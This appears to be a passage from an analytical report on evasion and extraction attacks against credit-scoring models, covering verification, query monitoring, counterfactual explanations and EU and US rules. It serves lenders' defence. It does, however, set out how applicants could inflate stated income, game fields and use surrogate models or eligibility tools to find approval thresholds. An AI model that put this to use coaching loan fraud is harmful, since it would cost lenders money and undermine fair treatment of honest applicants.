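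Suppose a scorecard gives 1 point for each $1,000 of income. It deducts 2 points for each percentage point of debt-to-income ratio and half a point for each percentage point of card utilisation, and gives one loan purpose 6 more points than another. An applicant earns $60,000 and pays $1,200 a month on debts. They could claim an income of up to $72,000 without attracting attention, and they have enough savings to cut their card utilisation from 60 to 40 per cent.

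| Field | Change | Points gained, nothing verified | Points gained, income verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | $60,000 to $72,000 | 12 | 0 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 24% to 20% | 8 | 0 |
| Loan purpose | To the higher-rated option | 6 | 6 |
| Card utilisation | 60% to 40% | 10 | 10 |
| Total | | 36 | 16 |

Verifying income removes 20 points, 12 that income contributes directly and 8 that it contributes through the ratio the lender calculates from it. Verifying the loan purpose, for instance by paying a builder directly, would remove only 6. A lender that can make only one check should therefore verify the field with the largest total effect, including its effect on calculated fields.

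With other kinds of model, verification still can't increase the largest reachable gain, because it only removes options. But the reduction may be larger or smaller than on a scorecard. For example, if the better loan purpose added its 6 points only when income was above $70,000, verifying income would remove those points too.

Verification also leaves a single-query attacker less margin for error. Suppose the applicant is 12 points short of the threshold on a surrogate whose error has a standard deviation of 8 points. By making every change in the table, they could clear the threshold by 24 points and be almost certain of approval. If the lender verifies income, they can clear it by at most 4 points, which gives a 69 per cent chance of approval under the formula from the theory section. For an applicant who starts 20 points short, verification reduces the best chance from 98 to 31 per cent.

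None of the lending experiments in earlier sections tested the same attack with and without a verified income, so the benefit of verification for a real model is unknown. Verification also doesn't stop applicants from making genuine changes, such as paying off a card or making a few purchases to influence a model that uses bank statements.

Checking a document an applicant supplies gives weaker protection than getting the data from the source, because the applicant could have altered the document. The Paypers, a trade publication on payments, reports that the US company Ocrolus has added a forensic tool to its checks of payslips and bank statements. The tool examines a file's metadata and structure as well as its contents. Ocrolus says about 12 per cent of applications show "suspicious activity".

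That figure comes from the company selling the checks, and without error rates it is weak evidence of how common forgery is. If the checks caught 80 per cent of forgeries and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of honest applications, about 9 per cent of applications would contain forgeries. If they wrongly flagged 10 per cent of honest applications, the share would be about 3 per cent.

### Why query monitoring has little to work with

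Some operators of online models watch for a series of similar inputs from the same user, which suggests a search for the decision boundary. An applicant who tried incomes of $60,000, $72,000 and $66,000 would be easy to spot. A single-query attacker runs those trials on a surrogate model, so the lender sees only the final application.

Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020), in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, argue that monitoring is ineffective against attackers who make few queries and don't adapt them to the answers, because those queries look like an ordinary user's. They did not test this, but the argument applies even more strongly when each person submits only one application.

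The lender could instead compare applications from different people, but 10,000 applications a month make about 50 million pairs. If one unrelated pair in a million looked as similar as two drafts of the same application, the lender would have about 50 false matches to investigate every month.

### Linking people, devices and lenders

The comparison becomes manageable if the lender records each applicant's phone number, device, network address and the bank account that will receive the loan, then links applicants who share any of these. Twenty applications from one laptop then form a cluster even if each has a different, verified name. They make only 190 pairs, so a pattern such as the same unusual loan purpose or steadily rising incomes is much easier to see.

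A link between applications is better used as a reason to verify more fields than as grounds for refusal. Clusters can form without an attack, because relatives share addresses and devices, and an honest broker may submit every client's application from the same office. Refusing everyone in a cluster would punish people because of who they live with or who helped them apply.

Attackers can also avoid the links. Aïvodji and colleagues describe a Sybil attack, in which one attacker opens accounts under several identities and divides the queries among them. Identity checks make this more expensive, because the attacker needs real people or convincing false identities instead of 30 SIM cards, but they don't stop a broker whose clients are all real.

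When someone applies to five lenders, each lender sees only one application. A credit bureau may record that several lenders requested the person's file, but not what income the applicant stated to each. To notice that the applicant stated five different incomes, the lenders would have to share the applications themselves. That would give them data about people they had refused, which is a privacy problem.

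### Five attempts by one attacker

A limit of one application per person does not limit how many people an attacker can work through. If each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success and the outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one approval in five attempts is:

1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%

Attempts against one model are unlikely to be independent, because a broker who prepares all five applications on the same surrogate repeats the surrogate's errors in each one. Suppose the surrogate has a 20 per cent chance of being good enough to give each application an even chance of approval, and otherwise none can succeed. Each attempt still has a 10 per cent chance overall, but the chance of at least one approval falls to 19 per cent.

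| How the five outcomes are related | At least one approval | Average number of approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 41% | 0.5 |
| The surrogate is either fairly good or useless | 19% | 0.5 |
| All succeed or all fail | 10% | 0.5 |

The average number of approvals is the same in every row, so the lender's expected loss doesn't depend on how the outcomes are related, assuming equal loans. But if the outcomes are closely related, most brokers get no bad loans approved and a few get many, which makes linking applications more valuable.

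A broker also learns from the first answer. In the example where the surrogate is either fairly good or useless, an approval raises the next attempt's chance of success from 10 to 50 per cent, and a refusal lowers it to about 6 per cent. A broker who corrects the surrogate after refusals might do better than 41 per cent over five attempts, but that is a query-based attack spread over several people.

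Applying to five different lenders makes the outcomes less closely related, since each lender has its own model and threshold. The outcomes still wouldn't be fully independent if the lenders had trained their models on similar credit files.

### What an explanation gives away

Refused applicants can also learn which way to change a field from a short reason such as "card utilisation too high". If the scorecard is linear, that direction is much of what an attacker needs to know.

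A counterfactual explanation is more revealing because it gives an altered application that the model would have approved. Aïvodji and colleagues describe it as a search for the record c that minimises:

L(B(c), y) + |c − x₀|

Here B is the model, x₀ is the original application and y is the desired decision. L penalises a record c that gets a decision other than y, and |c − x₀| penalises large changes. The resulting record tends to lie just on the approved side of the boundary.

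Aïvodji and colleagues tested whether someone could copy a model by collecting such explanations. They sent records to a neural network, received a decision and one counterfactual for each, and trained a surrogate on both. They measured how often the surrogate agreed with the network on new records. The datasets covered incomes in the 1994 US census (Adult Income), reoffending in Florida (COMPAS) and credit card defaults in Taiwan (Default Credit). For comparison, they trained other surrogates on a larger set of decisions without explanations.

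| Dataset | Agreement, 250 queries with explanations | Agreement, 1,000 queries with explanations | Agreement without explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 92% | 94–95% | 81% (8,059 queries) |
| COMPAS | 90–91% | 92–94% | 71–85% (1,192 queries) |
| Default Credit | 98% | 98–99% | 89% (4,948 queries) |

The surrogate agreed with the target about 90 per cent of the time or more after 250 queries on all three datasets. Knowing the target's architecture made little difference. The attacker also didn't need to adapt the queries to earlier responses, so all 250 could have been submitted at once.

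The comparison with ordinary extraction probably exaggerates the value of explanations. On the census and credit card data, the surrogates trained without explanations were about 76 and 78 per cent accurate, almost exactly the share of the larger class in each dataset, so they may have predicted the same class for everyone. If so, a surrogate could reach the 89 per cent agreement on credit cards without learning anything about individual borrowers, and the 98 per cent is less impressive than it looks.

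This matters even more for an attacker who doesn't know what typical records look like. When Aïvodji and colleagues generated the census queries at random from all possible values, agreement after 250 queries was about 83 per cent, barely above the 81 per cent in the table.

A real lender would also disclose less. It wouldn't let an outsider choose 250 records. It would normally explain only refusals, whereas the researchers received a counterfactual for every record. A broker could pool the explanations given to 250 refused clients, but those clients might all resemble one another.

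### One explanation per person

A single explanation can still reveal a lot if the model is simple. For a linear score w · x with threshold t, the nearest approved point to x₀ is:

c = x₀ + ((t − w · x₀) / ‖w‖²) · w

The difference between c and x₀ points in the same direction as the weights, so one explanation shows how all the fields compare and where the boundary lies. Suppose a two-field model refuses an applicant with an income of $60,000 and card utilisation of 60 per cent. The explanation suggests $63,000 and 56 per cent, counting $1,000 and one percentage point as equally large changes. The weights must be in the ratio 3 to −4, and the model approves anyone for whom:

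3 × income in thousands − 4 × utilisation ≥ −35

A broker could now work out that another client with an income of $50,000 needs utilisation of about 46 per cent or less.

If the lender instead suggested changing only one field, it would advise reducing utilisation to 53.75 per cent. That gives this applicant a clear target but doesn't show how much income counts towards the decision. For a neural network or a tree ensemble, even a full counterfactual describes the boundary only near one applicant, so copying such a model takes many explanations.

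An attacker strictly limited to one query gets the explanation too late to use it, but it helps with a later application or helps someone with similar finances. Giving each person several counterfactuals increases the risk, because agreement in the experiment rose with the number given per query.

Those alternatives also help honest applicants, who may be able to make one change but not another. A reason can reveal an error in the credit file, or show someone like Ana, from the first section, how much of her card debt to pay off. If the model is kept secret, creditworthy applicants may be refused because they guess wrongly about it.

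The danger depends partly on which field the lender names. Advice to reduce debt is fairly safe if the lender reads the debt from a credit file and lower debt really does improve repayment. But if the advice is to choose another loan purpose, applicants may change the label without becoming better risks. A lender that would be embarrassed to disclose such a reason has reason to remove the field from the model. Withholding the real reason would be worse, because the weakness would remain and the applicant could not challenge it.

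### Feedback before the formal application

Eligibility tools let people enter their details and see whether they would probably qualify before they apply, which can save them from a pointless refusal. But if a tool runs the lender's real model and accepts unlimited entries, applicants can query the model repeatedly before they apply, so an attack is no longer limited to a single query. Even if the tool answered only yes or no, an applicant could locate an income threshold between $60,000 and $85,000 to within $100 in eight tries by halving the range each time.

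The lender can limit the number of tries, require a verified identity, or give a broad answer such as "likely" or "unlikely". Getting income data directly from the source before giving any answer removes the main field an attacker could experiment with. Using a simpler model for the tool would also hide some detail, but it would give honest users less reliable advice, and attackers could still use it as a surrogate for the real model.

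### Duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on systems it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Essential Services* page, these include systems that score people for consumer loans or mortgages. They do not include support tools that give applicants "dynamic feedback" on how their answers may affect approval, as long as the tools play no part in the formal assessment. Such a tool could therefore reveal how a high-risk model behaves without being subject to the high-risk duties itself.

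A separate system for spotting altered applications might also fall outside the high-risk category. Mondaq's *High Risk AI in Financial Services* describes an exception for systems whose main purpose is fraud detection. The Commission's classification guidelines were still a draft when Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* summarised them in July 2026, so these boundaries could change.

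Article 15 of the EU AI Act, as given on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to inputs designed to make the model err, including "adversarial examples or model evasion".

Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) explain in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that the Act treats evasion as a matter of cybersecurity, not robustness. Robustness concerns accidental errors, and a system must be "as resilient as possible" against these, but it need only be "resilient" against deliberate attacks, to a degree that suits the risks. They read this difference as an acknowledgement that no complex model can resist every attack.

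They also propose treating a weakness as specific to AI if replacing the model with hand-written rules would remove it. By that test, Carla's choice of the higher-scoring loan purpose exploits an AI-specific weakness, but Ben's false income does not.

Article 15 refers to attacks by "unauthorised third parties", and it isn't clear that this includes an applicant filling in the lender's own form. Its cybersecurity paragraph mentions only technical solutions, whereas its robustness paragraph also mentions organisational measures. Nolte and colleagues consider it unclear whether providers must take organisational measures against attacks too, although the Act separately requires organisations that use the systems to take them. Application limits and manual income checks may therefore fall more clearly under the user's duties than the provider's.

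These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on 24 July 2026, sets 2 December 2027 as the start date for credit scoring and the other uses in the same annex. It cites delays in preparing the technical standards meant to tell providers how to comply. A private lender's system already in use before that date will come under the duties only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Lenders retrain their models regularly, so whether the duties cover an existing system may depend on whether retraining counts as a significant change.

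### Duties in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require US lenders to give refused applicants specific and accurate reasons. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) advised that lenders using AI can't simply tick a reason on its sample form if that reason doesn't reflect the actual decision. The duty applies even when the real factors would surprise the applicant, as Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials* (2023) notes. A specific reason still tells the applicant much less than a counterfactual would, because the lender needn't state what value would have led to approval.

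The Bureau's guidance has changed more than the underlying duty. In May 2025 the Bureau withdrew its circular on complex algorithms, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* reports that a new Circular 2026-03, dated 5 May 2026, restates the duty for machine-learning models. This needs confirmation from the Bureau because the new circular's number and subject closely resemble those of the withdrawn one.

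US banking regulators replaced their guidance on model risk in April 2026. They also withdrew a 1997 guide to examining credit scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers statistical models and AI that is neither generative nor agentic, including most credit models in this field. Regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, but they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

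The sections on testing and validation recommend testing a model on new data and later periods, comparing it with alternatives and checking its predictions against real outcomes. They don't mention deliberately altered inputs. A bank could follow all this advice and still miss a single-query attack, since a successful one would usually look like an ordinary default in the outcome data. The guidance also calls for independent experts to challenge a model, and a bank could ask them to attack it using a surrogate model.
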